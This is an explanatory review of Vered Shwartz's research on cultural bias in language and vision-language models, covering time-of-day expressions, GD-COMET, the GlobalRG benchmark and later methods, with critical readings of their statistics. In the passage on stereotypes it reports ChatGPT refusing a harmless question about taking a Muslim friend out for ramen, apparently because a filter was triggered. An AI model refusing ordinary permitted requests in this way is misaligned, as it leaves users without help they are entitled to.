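# Vered Shwartz's research on cultural gaps in language and vision-language models

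## The argument about Western English training data, and the first study (2022)

Vered Shwartz is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver who works on natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. Her *Curriculum Vitae for Faculty Members* (2025) lists a doctorate from Bar-Ilan University in Israel, postdoctoral posts at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington from 2019 to 2021, and a UBC post since September 2021. Her postdoctoral work dealt largely with commonsense reasoning, and since 2022 she and her students have studied whose common sense computers learn.

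Commonsense knowledge is everyday knowledge that people assume and rarely state. Sap, Shwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Commonsense Reasoning for Natural Language Processing*, give as examples that bumping into people annoys them and that rain makes the road slippery. Most people who hear that Aubrey was stronger but lost an arm wrestle to Alex would say that Aubrey felt disappointed. In UBC Computer Science's *Introducing Dr. Vered Shwartz, Natural Language Processing researcher* (2021), Shwartz explains that this inference depends on three unstated assumptions: arm wrestling needs strength, people expect the stronger person to win, and people dislike losing.

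A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict words, which lets it generate text. Auto-complete on a phone is a small example. Developers first pretrain a model on broad, general data such as web pages, and may then fine-tune it on a smaller, chosen dataset. A vision-language model learns from images together with text, so it can match, describe or locate what an image shows. Models also learn some common sense from the statistics of words. In *Lost in Automatic Translation*, a 2025 book for general readers, Shwartz notes that a language model will score "it's raining outside and the ground is wet" above the same sentence ending in "dry". It will also score "good Italian food" above "good British food", which is a cultural preference.

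### The argument

Shwartz set out the group's case for the public in early 2024, first with her master's student Mehar Bhatia in an interview, UBC Science's *ChatGPT has read almost the whole internet* (2024), and a month later in an article of her own, The Conversation's *Artificial intelligence needs to be trained on culturally diverse datasets*. It comes to six claims, which are worth keeping apart:

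- Models learn mostly from English text, and people in the United States wrote most of that text.
- Much common sense is local.
- Models therefore lack knowledge of things and practices from other cultures.
- Where a story leaves a custom unstated, models fill in the Western one, often the North American one.
- Models describe other cultures through stereotypes.
- Users elsewhere must adapt to North American norms or get worse service.

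The figures behind the first claim are rough. According to The Conversation, 59% of websites were in English in January 2023. *AI Language Technologies are Powerful—But Not Without Limits* (Shwartz, 2025) adds that Meta's Llama 2 was reportedly trained on a corpus that was 90% English. The inference from "English" to "American" is based on the 300 million English speakers in the United States, without a count of how much of the text Americans wrote.

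Shwartz gives many examples to support the second claim. A Hebrew cake recipe told the cook to preheat the oven to 180 degrees. Google Translate translated the line perfectly for her Canadian partner, but if he had had less baking experience, he would have set the oven to 180 degrees Fahrenheit. Afternoon starts soon after noon for an American but around 4 pm for a Hebrew speaker such as Shwartz, an example from the book that Ankerstein (2026) highlights in *Reviews*.

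The third and fourth claims sound alike but need different evidence. Missing knowledge shows up when someone asks a model about a custom directly. In the UBC Science interview, Bhatia gives the example of a picture of a woman in Somalia getting a henna tattoo. Asked why she might want one, a model answered that she wanted to buy henna. After training on culturally diverse data (the GD-COMET work of 2023), it answered that she was about to marry. A default shows up only when the question leaves the custom unstated and the model has to supply it. A model can fail that test and still answer correctly when asked about the custom directly.

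Tipping is the group's standard example of a default. In 2023 ChatGPT suggested that a couple who tipped four per cent at a restaurant in Madrid were frugal, short of money or unhappy with the service. Spaniards rarely tip, so four per cent more likely meant that the service was exceptional. By early 2024, The Conversation reports, ChatGPT cited cultural differences when a user asked whether a tip was appropriate, and Shwartz could not tell whether more training data or a patch by OpenAI had caused the change. Ankerstein asked about tipping again in January 2026 and also found the bias corrected. Yet in November 2025 Shwartz was still using a five per cent tip to show what models get wrong. These reports may not conflict, because a model that can correctly say what is customary may still apply its default when asked why somebody left five per cent. A few prompts are also weak evidence about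 a product that changes every few months.

Other examples of defaults in The Conversation are also anecdotal. ChatGPT explained why guests who arrived at 8:30 pm were late, though nobody had given the time of the invitation, and the image generator DALL-E 3 drew breakfast as pancakes, bacon and eggs. The article also cites somewhat stronger evidence from two 2023 studies, one from the University of Copenhagen and one from the AI company Anthropic. Both gave language models questionnaires that social scientists use to compare values across countries, and both found that the models' answers were closest to those of Americans.

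The group only recently measured the gap between having cultural knowledge and applying it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, wrote 3,672 conversations that end in a question about a picture, such as what the temperature is. The right unit for the answer depends on which of ten countries the user is from, and the conversation hints at the country through details like the name of a shop or the format of a phone number. When asked directly where the user came from, the models were almost never right without hints, about 80% correct with one hint and almost perfect with two. They chose the right unit 30% to 60% of the time without hints, and improved much more slowly as hints were added. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the larger models nearly closed the gap, which shows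 that they had the information but had not been using it. All the models tested were small or inexpensive by 2026 standards, and the bigger ones did better, so the gap may well be smaller in the strongest current systems.

One result in the same paper fits poorly with the simple version of the argument. Without hints, the models mostly declined to guess a country, and when they did guess they usually said the United States, yet they overwhelmingly chose metric units. Word frequency doesn't explain this either. In a large web corpus, Miao and colleagues found metric and imperial units of size about equally often, and about 70% of the units of speed were imperial. So a model's default can differ from both American practice and the most common usage in its training text.

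The claim about stereotypes has the least support. In UBC Language Sciences' *LangSci Meets AI Series #3* (2024), Shwartz traces them partly to what people post online and partly to later stages of development, where unrepresentative human raters judge the answers and mostly US-based engineers decide what counts as offensive. Her worst example is ChatGPT refusing to say whether one could take a Muslim friend out for ramen, apparently because the word "Muslim" triggered a filter. Rebalancing the pretraining text would not fix that failure.

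Shwartz and Bhatia warn of "suboptimal performance" for anyone who does not write to North American norms, and the article adds that people may come to write alike and that automated résumé screening may discriminate. In the book, Shwartz recalls an earlier case with speech, when Siri and Alexa ignored people until they faked an American accent. Ankerstein doubts that users adapting their writing is a serious problem, since people have always shifted their style to suit the listener. Settling this would require observing users.

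### Which hours are "morning"?

The group's first study of culture, *Good Night at 4 pm?!* (Shwartz, 2022), tested which hours people mean by morning, noon, afternoon, evening and night. It built on *Grounding the Semantics of Part-of-Day Nouns Worldwide using Twitter* (Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez, 2018), which collected greetings in 53 languages and variants during the autumn of 2016 and kept about 10.5 million tweets with a known country and local time. In those tweets, people in the United States wrote "good afternoon" at 13:26 on average, and people in Spain at 16:44. Shwartz turned this observation into a task of predicting the hours at which each time expression starts and ends in a given language.

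To get a human standard, Shwartz paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to say when each part of the day starts and ends: 100 in the United States, 100 in India, 91 in Brazil and 58 in Italy. They agreed fairly well on morning and noon, but less on afternoon and evening. Night began on average at 6:59 pm in the United States, 6:22 pm in Italy, 4:49 pm in India and 3:16 pm in Brazil. Many Brazilians pointed out that Portuguese has one word, *noite*, for evening and night, and that darkness falls quickly in the tropics. That explains an early night, but 3:16 pm is still surprisingly early. The way the times were averaged may also have contributed. If three people start the night at 7 pm and a fourth at midnight, counting midnight as hour 0 gives an average of 2:15 pm.

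Shwartz then tried three methods of predicting the hours, all meant to work in any language without hand-built rules.

The extractive method searches Wikipedia for clock times and counts which hours turn up in the same paragraph as each expression. That gives each expression *i* a distribution D over the 24 hours. An optimisation program then picks a start S and an end E for all five expressions at once so as to maximise

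Σᵢ Σₕ within(h, Sᵢ, Eᵢ) · Dᵢ[h]

where "within" is 1 if hour *h* falls inside the chosen range and 0 otherwise. The ranges may not overlap, they must follow the order of the day, and only night may run past midnight.

The other two methods use multilingual BERT, a language model trained on Wikipedia in many languages that can fill in blanks. One has the model complete sentences such as "It happened in the morning, at ___", turns the scores for each hour into a distribution and runs the same optimisation. For languages that use a 12-hour clock, it also scores "am" and "pm" and multiplies these by the score for the hour, so if 9:00 scores 0.3 and "am" scores 0.9, 9 in the morning gets 0.27 and 9 at night gets 0.03. The other method has the model fill in the start and end times directly, in "The morning starts at ___" and "The morning ends at ___".

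When the extractive method is applied to English, a Wikipedia sentence containing "Every evening at 18:45" adds one to evening's count for hour 18. The program uses all the counts to divide the day into morning (4:00 to 12:00), noon (12:00 to 13:00), afternoon (13:00 to 17:00), evening (17:00 to 18:00) and night (18:00 to 4:00). It assigns hour 18 to night despite that sentence because it chooses the best division of the whole day. The method and the American workers agree that 7:30 pm is night, but they disagree between 6:00 and 6:59 pm, when the workers' night has not yet begun. The score is the percentage of the day's 1,440 minutes labeled correctly, so those 59 minutes account for about 4 of the nearly 16 points the method loses on English.

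| Method | English | Hindi | Italian | Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extractive (Wikipedia counts) | 84.3% | 80.4% | 90.1% | 65.0% |
| Multilingual BERT, hour distribution | 63.3% | 54.2% | 80.6% | 77.3% |
| Multilingual BERT, start and end | 49.2% | 63.5% | 55.3% | 95.5% |
| Twitter greetings (baseline) | 80.7% | 60.7% | 71.9% | 79.5% |

Counting did better than the language model, BERT, in every language except Portuguese. It also beat a baseline built from the Twitter greetings in three of four languages, but the margin was wide only in Hindi and Italian, where the baseline had just 6,069 and 4,821 tweets, compared with more than a million each for English and Portuguese. BERT barely distinguished between the hours. Its distributions had an average entropy of 3.09, close to the 3.18 that would mean all 24 hours were equally likely. Shwartz checked 25 of the English extractions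 used for the counts by hand and found that 72% were valid. The invalid ones included Bible references such as 1:19, which the search had mistaken for clock times.

The scoring is generous because the workers' ranges overlap and any expression that covers a given minute counts as correct. In Italian, the extractive method starts the night at 10 pm, more than three and a half hours after the workers do, and still scores 90.1% accuracy. The Hindi result is harder to defend, because the listed hours have night running from 2 pm to 10 am, yet the accuracy is 80.4%.

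This matters because Shwartz next applied the extractive method to 23 more languages with no human answers to check against. Some of the 27 timetables look sensible. Norwegian and Swedish differ only in whether morning starts at 7 or at 6. Italian and Chinese differ only between 8 and 10 pm, which is evening in one and night in the other, so they agree on 22 of 24 hours, or 92%. Spanish and Portuguese also agree on 92%, and the method finds no separate evening in either. Other timetables are artefacts. Finnish gets a 20-hour night because 81.9% of the Finnish matches were for "night", and Arabic gets an afternoon from 3 to 4 am. Shwartz attributes the similarity between Italian and Chinese to similar sleeping hours, citing evidence that Italian men and Chinese women go to bed and get up at about the same times. That explanation is weak because it compares men in one country with women in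 the other. The study's reliable evidence is the four sets of human answers, which support the claim that common sense differs from place to place.

Shwartz did not test the claim about defaults, because she queried BERT about each language's words in that language. The closest later test is again by Miao and colleagues, who showed models 24 images and asked whether it was morning, noon, afternoon, evening or night, with more or fewer hints about the user's country. The task had no correct answers to score. The models changed their answers as they received more hints, and their initial answers on time and quantity words sometimes leaned towards the country where the model was produced.

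The 2022 study uses language as a stand-in for culture, mainly because text collections and language models exist for languages and not for countries. Shwartz expects the Portuguese hours to reflect Brazil more than Portugal. In the Twitter data, "good afternoon" averages 14:47 in Brazil and 15:27 in Portugal. Shwartz recruited the human respondents by country, so their answers use country as a stand-in for language. Only 16% of the Indian workers were native Hindi speakers, compared with 35% for Tamil and 24% for English, so the table's Hindi column compares Hindi text with the habits of people who mostly grew up speaking another language. In The Conversation, Shwartz gives this mismatch between language and country as one reason to doubt that a separate model for each language would solve the problem, since a French model would represent France better than the rest of the French-speaking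 world.

Greeting times also vary within a country. Vilares and Gómez-Rodríguez found that in the United States, the average time is 8:33 for "good morning" and 8:09 for "buenos días". They tentatively attribute the gap to jobs that start early.

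## GD-COMET: adding cultural knowledge to a commonsense model (2023)

The group's next project tried to change a model rather than measure one. In *GD-COMET* ("GD" stands for "geo-diverse"), Bhatia and Shwartz (2023) took COMET, a model that generates commonsense inferences, and trained it further on statements about many cultures. A commonsense inference is a statement that a model derives from a sentence using everyday knowledge, such as what a person probably wants or feels after an event.

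### How COMET works

COMET learned from inferences that people wrote by hand. To build *ATOMIC*, Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (2018) gathered 24,000 common events from stories, books and other texts and replaced the people in them with "PersonX" and "PersonY". They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer questions about each event based on nine fixed relations, such as what PersonX intended, what PersonX had to do beforehand and how others will react. If PersonX pays PersonY a compliment, the workers' inferences include that X wanted to be nice, that Y will feel flattered and that Y will return the compliment. The collection holds 877,000 inferences, and other workers accepted 86% of a sample as valid. One inference in the collection is that PersonX "needs to dial 911" before calling the police, which is wrong in most places outside North America.

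A collection like this covers only the events in it. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, therefore fine-tuned a language model on it, so that the model could produce inferences about new events. Each training example has three parts: an event *s*, a relation *r* and the worker's answer *o*. The model reads *s* and *r* and learns to produce *o* word by word, by minimising

L = −Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

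where the sum runs over the words of *o*. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word the worker actually wrote. COMET therefore learns to answer as the workers did, and Bhatia and Shwartz, who describe the workers as North American, argue that it took on their perspective too.

Bhatia and Shwartz illustrate COMET's failure with the sentence "PersonX eats a dutch baby". COMET inferred that PersonX would want "to throw up" or "wash the baby", and that others would see PersonX as mean. GD-COMET inferred that PersonX would want a full stomach and feel satiated. A Dutch baby is a baked pancake eaten mainly in the United States, despite its name, so COMET's mistake reflects a literal reading of an unfamiliar phrase more than a North American outlook. The answer may also have been in GD-COMET's training data, since they quote a definition of the dish from their training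 source.

### Two stages of training

That source was CANDLE, a collection of 1.1 million English statements that Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues extracted from 365 million web pages and described in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale* (2022). Their program finds sentences that mention a group and keeps those that make a general claim. It keeps "Germans like their currywurst", for example, but not "I visited Germany to eat currywurst". It then sorts the sentences by topic, such as food, clothing or rituals, and clusters similar ones. Each cluster gets a score from 0 to 1, which is the average of four measures: how often the statement occurs, how far it sets the group apart from others, how specific it is and how well it fits its topic.

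Bhatia and Shwartz kept the 770,000 statements that scored above 0.5 and describe them as highly distinctive, but more than two thirds of the collection passes this filter, and distinctiveness makes up only a quarter of the score. They also describe CANDLE as covering 386 cultures, but these are 272 places (including continents and US states), 14 religions and 100 occupations, such as firefighter and lawyer. Only about 682,000 of CANDLE's statements concern places, so at least 88,000 of the statements used for GD-COMET must be about religions or occupations.

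In the first stage, Bhatia and Shwartz continued the pretraining of BART-Large, the language model on which the latest version of COMET is built, on these statements. BART learns by restoring text in which words are hidden or deleted, longer stretches are blanked out, or sentences are shuffled. For example, one CANDLE statement is that people in South Asia often use henna in bridal makeup, and a model that can restore the word "henna" in that sentence has learned something about South Asian weddings. Bhatia and Shwartz call the resulting model GD-BART.

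In the second stage they fine-tuned GD-BART on ATOMIC-2020, an enlarged version of ATOMIC that has 1.33 million entries and 23 relations and also covers physical objects and the order of events. They followed the method and settings that Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) used to train the standard COMET in *COMET-ATOMIC 2020*, so the CANDLE stage is the intended difference between the two models.

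They expected the cultural knowledge to survive the second stage because of an experiment by Bosselut and colleagues. Human judges in that experiment accepted 56% of COMET's inferences when its training started from a pretrained language model, compared with 50% when it started from random values. Knowledge from general text had evidently carried over, so knowledge from cultural text might too. But the difference between pretraining on a large corpus and no pretraining is much bigger than the difference made by 770,000 extra sentences. The second stage might also have overwritten part of the first, since it used more examples, largely from North Americans.

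With the two-stage design, Bhatia and Shwartz didn't have to collect a new version of ATOMIC from workers around the world. But the model had to combine facts about, for example, Iranian food with North American patterns of inference, because its training data didn't include what people in Iran would conclude from an event. Bhatia and Shwartz acknowledge this limit, writing that it isn't enough to record which things exist in a culture and that future data should also cover how people there perceive and interpret them.

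### What the human judges found

To compare the models, Bhatia and Shwartz wrote 20 sentences for each of five countries, using templates about clothing, food, drinks and festivals, such as "PersonX wears [concept] in [country]". Each model generated five inferences per sentence for each of 34 relations, or 3,400 per country. (Fourteen of these relations are not among the 23 in ATOMIC-2020, and they do not explain how the model learned them.) Ten graduate students, two from each country, graded inferences from 0 to 3 on three criteria: whether they were accurate and fitted the culture, whether they avoided stereotypes, and whether the language was correct and idiomatic. In the table, the first number in each cell is for COMET and the second for GD-COMET.

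| Country | Cultural relevance | Stereotype avoidance | Linguistic accuracy | Agreement between judges (κ) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 2.32 → 2.62 | 2.16 → 2.54 | 2.65 → 2.73 | 0.71 → 0.74 |
| South Korea | 1.93 → 2.13 | 1.86 → 1.92 | 2.32 → 2.35 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| Nigeria | 1.97 → 2.25 | 1.98 → 1.92 | 2.27 → 2.35 | 0.61 → 0.59 |
| Iran | 2.09 → 2.27 | 2.31 → 2.38 | 2.42 → 2.58 | 0.63 → 0.76 |
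| Indonesia | 2.28 → 2.43 | 2.36 → 2.46 | 2.55 → 2.58 | 0.66 → 0.77 |

Cohen's kappa (κ) is 0 when two judges agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. It averaged 0.66 for COMET and 0.70 for GD-COMET, which is fairly good for such a subjective task.

Cultural relevance rose in all five countries, by 0.22 points on average. Stereotype avoidance improved clearly only in India and fell slightly in Nigeria, so Bhatia and Shwartz's summary that GD-COMET "consistently outperforms" COMET is a little too strong. South Korea and Nigeria also have identical GD-COMET scores on two criteria, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. With two judges per country and no significance test, the smaller differences mean little, and the paper does not report whether the judges knew which model had produced an inference. The concepts in the test sentences also seem to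 come from CANDLE, which would favour GD-COMET because it was trained on CANDLE. The evaluation included no Western country, so it can't show that COMET does worse outside North America. COMET's inferences for these five countries were already tolerable, at 2.1 out of 3 for relevance.

Nigeria's lower score for stereotypes could be noise, but the way CANDLE was built is a reason to take it seriously. CANDLE's extraction doesn't separate outsiders' descriptions from insiders', and an English web page about a Nigerian custom may have been written by a tourist or a food blogger. Nguyen and colleagues had crowd workers check samples, including one drawn from 196 countries, and the workers flagged only about 1% as offensive. However, most workers on the platform live in the United States or India, so few of them were likely to recognise a stereotype about Nigeria. In a sample about five well-known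 countries, the workers rated single sentences at 1.21 out of 2 for plausibility, compared with 1.50 for summaries of whole clusters. GD-COMET must have learned mainly from the single sentences, because there are only 60,000 summaries.

Nguyen and colleagues warned against using CANDLE's output in other tasks "without further thorough review". Bhatia and Shwartz report no review beyond the score threshold. They acknowledge that CANDLE may stereotype some cultures and underrepresent others, and they suggest measuring these biases, filtering the statements and collecting more data.

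### The test on film and television images

A second experiment tested whether the inferences help with another task. It used GD-VCR, a set of 886 multiple-choice questions about 328 images from four regions, mostly taken from films and television series, which Yin, Li and colleagues introduced in *Broaden the Vision* (2021). Annotators picked scenes typical of their own region, such as weddings and festivals. Other people who knew the culture wrote each question and its right answer, for instance that someone is happy because two others are getting married. A program selected the three wrong answers from the correct answers to questions about Western films.

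Yin and colleagues found that the difficulty lies mostly in interpreting a scene. One image model did 6 points worse on East Asian images than on Western ones when asked simple questions, such as what someone is wearing, and 16 points worse on questions like the one about the wedding. These figures are rough because there were at most 26 simple questions per region.

To feed inferences to an image model, Bhatia and Shwartz adapted *VLC-BERT*, a system that Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2022) from their own group had built around COMET. A captioning program first describes the image. GD-COMET receives the question, the nouns from the caption and the name of the country, and generates five inferences for each of the 34 relations, 170 in all. Another program keeps the inferences closest in meaning to the question and combines them into a single vector, giving more weight to those that training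 has shown to be useful. The image model takes this vector, the question, a possible answer and the regions of the image, and scores the answer. Bhatia and Shwartz trained the system only on Western films, always with the country tag "North America", and then tested it on GD-VCR with the real countries. The version with COMET received the same tags, so missing information about the country does not explain its lower scores.

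| Region (questions) | No inferences | GD-BART | COMET | GD-COMET | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| West (275) | 65.27% | 57.69% | 66.78% | 69.93% | 91.23% |
| South Asia (221) | 64.92% | 54.35% | 64.25% | 68.17% | 92.98% |
| Africa (108) | 58.17% | 51.87% | 57.71% | 64.81% | 87.93% |
| East Asia (282) | 47.88% | 41.87% | 49.64% | 53.07% | 83.05% |
| All (886) | 58.63% | 52.69% | 59.59% | 63.51% | 88.84% |

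Overall accuracy was almost 4 points higher with GD-COMET's inferences than with COMET's, and almost 5 points higher than with no inferences. This result looks solid because Bhatia and Shwartz trained each system three times, and the worst run with GD-COMET (62.6%) beat the best run with COMET (59.8%).

It is less clear that knowledge of non-Western cultures caused the gain. If it had, accuracy should have risen most on images from outside the West, but only the African images showed a clearly larger gain. Accuracy on them rose 7.1 points over COMET, compared with 3.2 for the West, 3.4 for East Asia and 3.9 for South Asia. The gap between the West and Africa shrank from 9.1 points to 5.1, while the gap between the West and East Asia barely changed, from 17.1 to 16.9. The African result is also the least certain, because the gain amounts to about eight of 108 questions, and the best COMET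 run did as well there as the worst GD-COMET run. Both Yin and colleagues and Bhatia and Shwartz note that the African images come mainly from East Africa, so the result is weak evidence about the rest of the continent.

GD-COMET may have improved in the West because CANDLE also describes Western countries and US states, or because extra training on 770,000 clear general statements improved the model's inferences on any subject. Bhatia and Shwartz did not include a version trained on the same number of sentences without cultural content, which would have tested the second explanation.

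The scores in the last column come from workers in the United Kingdom and the United States, who answered 40 questions per region. They did slightly better on South Asia than on the West, so a person can apparently answer many of these questions from the scene, without much local knowledge. They did 8 points worse on East Asia than on the West, so some of the models' gap on East Asia may come from harder questions.

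The system scored 6 points lower with inferences from GD-BART, the model with only the first stage of training, than with no inferences. Bhatia and Shwartz take this as evidence that the model needs the structured ATOMIC training to produce relevant output. That makes sense, because GD-BART had learned to repair sentences about cultures but not to infer a conclusion from an event and a relation. Its output probably added mostly noise to the image model's input.

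### Later ways of adding cultural knowledge

Small specialised models like COMET made sense when general models were worse at the task. In 2020, Hwang and colleagues found that people's acceptance rate was about 12 points higher for COMET's inferences than for those of GPT-3, a model more than 430 times larger. Large language models have since improved so much that researchers now mostly try to add cultural knowledge to them directly. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) compares three general methods: further pretraining on plain text, fine-tuning on labelled examples, and retrieval, in which a program looks up relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. GD-COMET used the first two, with further pretraining on CANDLE and fine-tuning on ATOMIC-2020.

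Retrieving statements from CANDLE had improved GPT-3's answers to cultural questions before GD-COMET existed. Nguyen and colleagues gave GPT-3 the two most relevant CANDLE statements with each of 500 cultural quiz questions, and its accuracy rose from 77.0% to 81.4%. Statements that GPT-3 wrote itself lowered its accuracy to 75.4%. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged, so people can inspect and correct the statements it relies on. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (2025) applies the method to newer models, using a knowledge base built from four cultural collections and an optional step in which the model discards irrelevant results. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Processing in Large Language Models* (2025) uses retrieval for Hakka culture, partly to keep models from inventing facts about a minority.

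The closest successor to GD-COMET, *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (Tonga, Liu and colleagues, 2026), extracts cultural knowledge from a language model instead of adding it to one. It used GPT-4o instead of crowd workers to write ATOMIC-style inferences about daily life in five countries. Judges from each country found 81% to 97% of the English inferences correct, but only 40% to 81% specific to the country. The inferences were mostly better in English, even for non-English-speaking countries. For Egypt, the share of specific inferences fell from 57% in English to 13% in Arabic.

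Tonga and colleagues then added the inferences to the prompts of twelve small models. The best variants gained only 1.2 points on average on a test about Indonesia and 0.4 on one about Arab countries, and the effect varied widely. With the same Arabic inferences, one model rose from 49.3% to 59.6% on the Arab test and another fell from 49.3% to 37.2%. The inferences helped more with writing. Judges rated English stories written with them as more culturally relevant for all three models and all three countries tested. Larger models may gain less, since they already know more. The study of measurement units by Miao and colleagues suggests that their difficulty is often in applying what they know.

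In *CALM*, Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning on cultural data treats culture as fixed and can reinforce the biases in that data, while instructions in a prompt give inconsistent results. Their system learns to separate what a user is asking from cultural signals such as honorifics and tone, and revises answers that do not fit the culture it has inferred. They report better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks.

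In later master's work, *Exploring cultural competence in language and multimodal models*, Bhatia (2024) assembled CulturalSnap, a large set of images with texts from 50 cultures, to train vision-language models on cultural differences directly instead of feeding written inferences to an image model.

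## GlobalRG: testing image models on 50 countries (2024)

Bhatia and Shwartz had tested GD-COMET on film and television images from four regions. With three UBC colleagues, they then built GlobalRG, a benchmark (a fixed test for comparing models) that covers 50 countries and tests vision-language models directly. *From Local Concepts to Universals* (Bhatia, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) describes its two tasks. In the retrieval task, a model searches a collection of images for things that every culture has, such as breakfast. In the grounding task, it has to locate an object from one culture in an image, such as a *molinillo*, a Mexican whisk.

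### Searching for breakfast

For the retrieval task, Bhatia and colleagues started from a published list of 369 "human universals" and picked 20 that a photograph can show, including breakfast, dance, farming, funeral and marriage. For each concept in each country they took three sentences from CANDLE, such as one about the mehendi ceremony at Indian weddings, and used them to search Google Images. One of the researchers checked every image and threw out collages, low-resolution images and images with text in them. The collection has three images per concept and country, or 3,000 in all. (The paper's list names only 49 countries. The missing one may be Somalia, which turns up in the results.)

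CLIP, one of the seven models Bhatia and colleagues tested, has one component that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Huang, Fan and colleagues explain in *CultureCLIP* (2025) that training brings the numbers for matching images and captions closer together and pushes mismatched ones apart. To search for "breakfast", a program ranks all 3,000 images by how close their numbers are to those for the word. Bhatia's team left out GPT-4V and Gemini because neither model could search a large collection of images.

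They used two scores. Precision@k is the share of the first k images that show the right concept, so if four of the first five images for "breakfast" show breakfast, precision@5 is 80%. Diversity@k measures how evenly the first k images are spread over countries, or over ten world regions. The paper prints it as

diversity@k = −(1 / log(1/m)) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the images that come from country *i* and m is the number of countries among them. This can't be right, because log(1/m) is negative and so the result is negative too. The intended score must be the entropy of the shares divided by the highest value it can reach:

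diversity@k = −(1 / log k) Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

This is 0 when all the images come from one country and 1 when each comes from a different one. Suppose two of five images come from Japan and one each from Kenya, Peru and Italy. The shares are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and their entropy is 1.33. Dividing by log 5 (1.61) gives 0.83, while dividing by log 4, for the four countries present, would give 0.96. The appendix, which multiplies the scores by 100, lists 82.77 repeatedly and never 96, so Bhatia and colleagues must have divided by log k.

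| Model | Precision@5 | Country diversity@5 | Region diversity@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP | 72.5 | 93.96 | 66.71 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.5 | 95.69 | 73.39 |
| CoCa | 81.0 | 98.27 | 68.18 |
| TCL | 76.0 | 92.78 | 74.04 |
| ALBEF | 68.0 | 92.24 | 65.75 |
| BLIP-2 | 74.0 | 98.27 | 74.25 |
| FLAVA | 60.0 | 96.54 | 72.32 |

The high country scores mean very little. Every country has the same number of images in the collection, so five images drawn at random would score about 97, or 98 if all five showed the right concept. The differences between models are also tiny. CLIP scored 93.96 because a country appeared twice for seven of the 20 concepts, and CoCa scored 98.27 because this happened for two.

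Bhatia and colleagues describe the region scores as notably lower than the country scores. Most of that drop comes from the makeup of the collection, since 13 of the 49 listed countries are in Europe, nine are in Africa, and only Jamaica is in the Caribbean. A random draw would score about 77 by region, so the models' scores of 66 to 74 show only a mild preference for some regions. The preference is much stronger for particular concepts. CLIP's first five images of funerals came from China, Germany, Italy, France and the United Kingdom, which scores 100 by country and 31 by region. But Bhatia and colleagues found no country or region that the models favoured consistently across concepts.

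A model can also get a high diversity score with the wrong images. For "dinner", BLIP-2's first five images scored 100 for both countries and regions, and 0 for precision. (All seven models did badly on dinner, probably because a photograph of a meal rarely shows what time it is.)

The paper's explanation of why some models did better is weak. Bhatia and colleagues credit CoCa's results to the three billion images in JFT, a private Google dataset. But the version of CoCa listed in their appendix has "laion2B" in its name, which suggests it was trained on LAION-2B, the two-billion-image dataset they list for OpenCLIP. The appendix also seems to swap the versions of CLIP and OpenCLIP, and it gives CLIP precision@5 scores of 50% and 90% on some concepts, which are impossible with five images. TCL was trained on only four million images and came second on precision. So these results don't show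 that more training data makes a model's choices more diverse.

Neither score measures what the images show beyond the concept itself. Bhatia and colleagues looked at the first five images that CLIP, CoCa and BLIP-2 retrieved for each of four concepts. The breakfasts were mostly eggs, sausages and toast, although CLIP's came from five countries, including South Africa, Kenya, Canada and Australia. The funeral images mostly showed black dresses. BLIP-2 tended to retrieve weddings from the Middle East, but its images still showed white dresses. The farming images varied more. Those from CLIP and BLIP-2 mostly showed Western machinery and large green fields, while CoCa's showed people working in fields in Africa and the Middle East.

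This is directly relevant to the claim that models default to Western customs when nobody specifies a custom, because the word "breakfast" doesn't specify a country. But the evidence is 60 images, and Bhatia and colleagues don't say how many of the 150 breakfasts in the collection include eggs. If most of them do, even a model with no bias toward eggs would retrieve them. Eggs and toast are also an ordinary breakfast for many people in Kenya and South Africa, and many brides outside the West wear white, so an image can look Western and still be typical of its country.

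### Locating a bayong

For the grounding task, Bhatia and colleagues took 50 terms from CANDLE for each of 15 countries, covering things such as foods, clothing and rituals. They paid people from each culture $50 to find an image of each thing on Google and draw a box around it. The image had to include other things as well, or the task would be trivial. For example, an image of gochujang, a Korean sauce, might show it among other dishes. The researchers kept the 591 images in which the box filled less than 30% of the area and an object detector found at least three objects.

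A model receives the image and the term and returns a box. Its score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the model's box and the human's box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. An answer counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5. A box of the right size but a third of its width too far to the left scores exactly 0.5 and fails. When other people redrew the boxes, their average overlap with the originals ranged from 0.80 for Vietnam to 0.95 for Poland, so people can do the task reliably.

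Grounding DINO, a specialist model for locating objects, averaged 47.99% accuracy. The other four models (KOSMOS-2, MiniGPT-v2, QwenVL and LLaVA-1.5), generalists that output the corners of a bounding box as text, did worse. Averaged over the five models, accuracy was 64.61% on North America, 46.99% on Latin America and 44.49% on Europe. The generalists scored 18.75% to 27.5% on South East Asia and 31% to 35% on East Asia. Grounding DINO was weakest on the Middle East, at 25%.

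Bhatia and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models learned mostly from North American images. But the test's 26 North American images are all Canadian. With so few, one image changes the score by almost four points, and the margin of error for a single model is about 18 points either way. Canada's lead over Latin America could therefore be partly chance, though the generalist models' gap between Canada and South East Asia is too large for chance to explain. The test also represents Europe with only Poland and Russia, and the Middle East with only Israel. Since it includes no Western European country, and Latin America scores slightly higher than Europe, the results don't show a clear divide between Western and non-Western regions.

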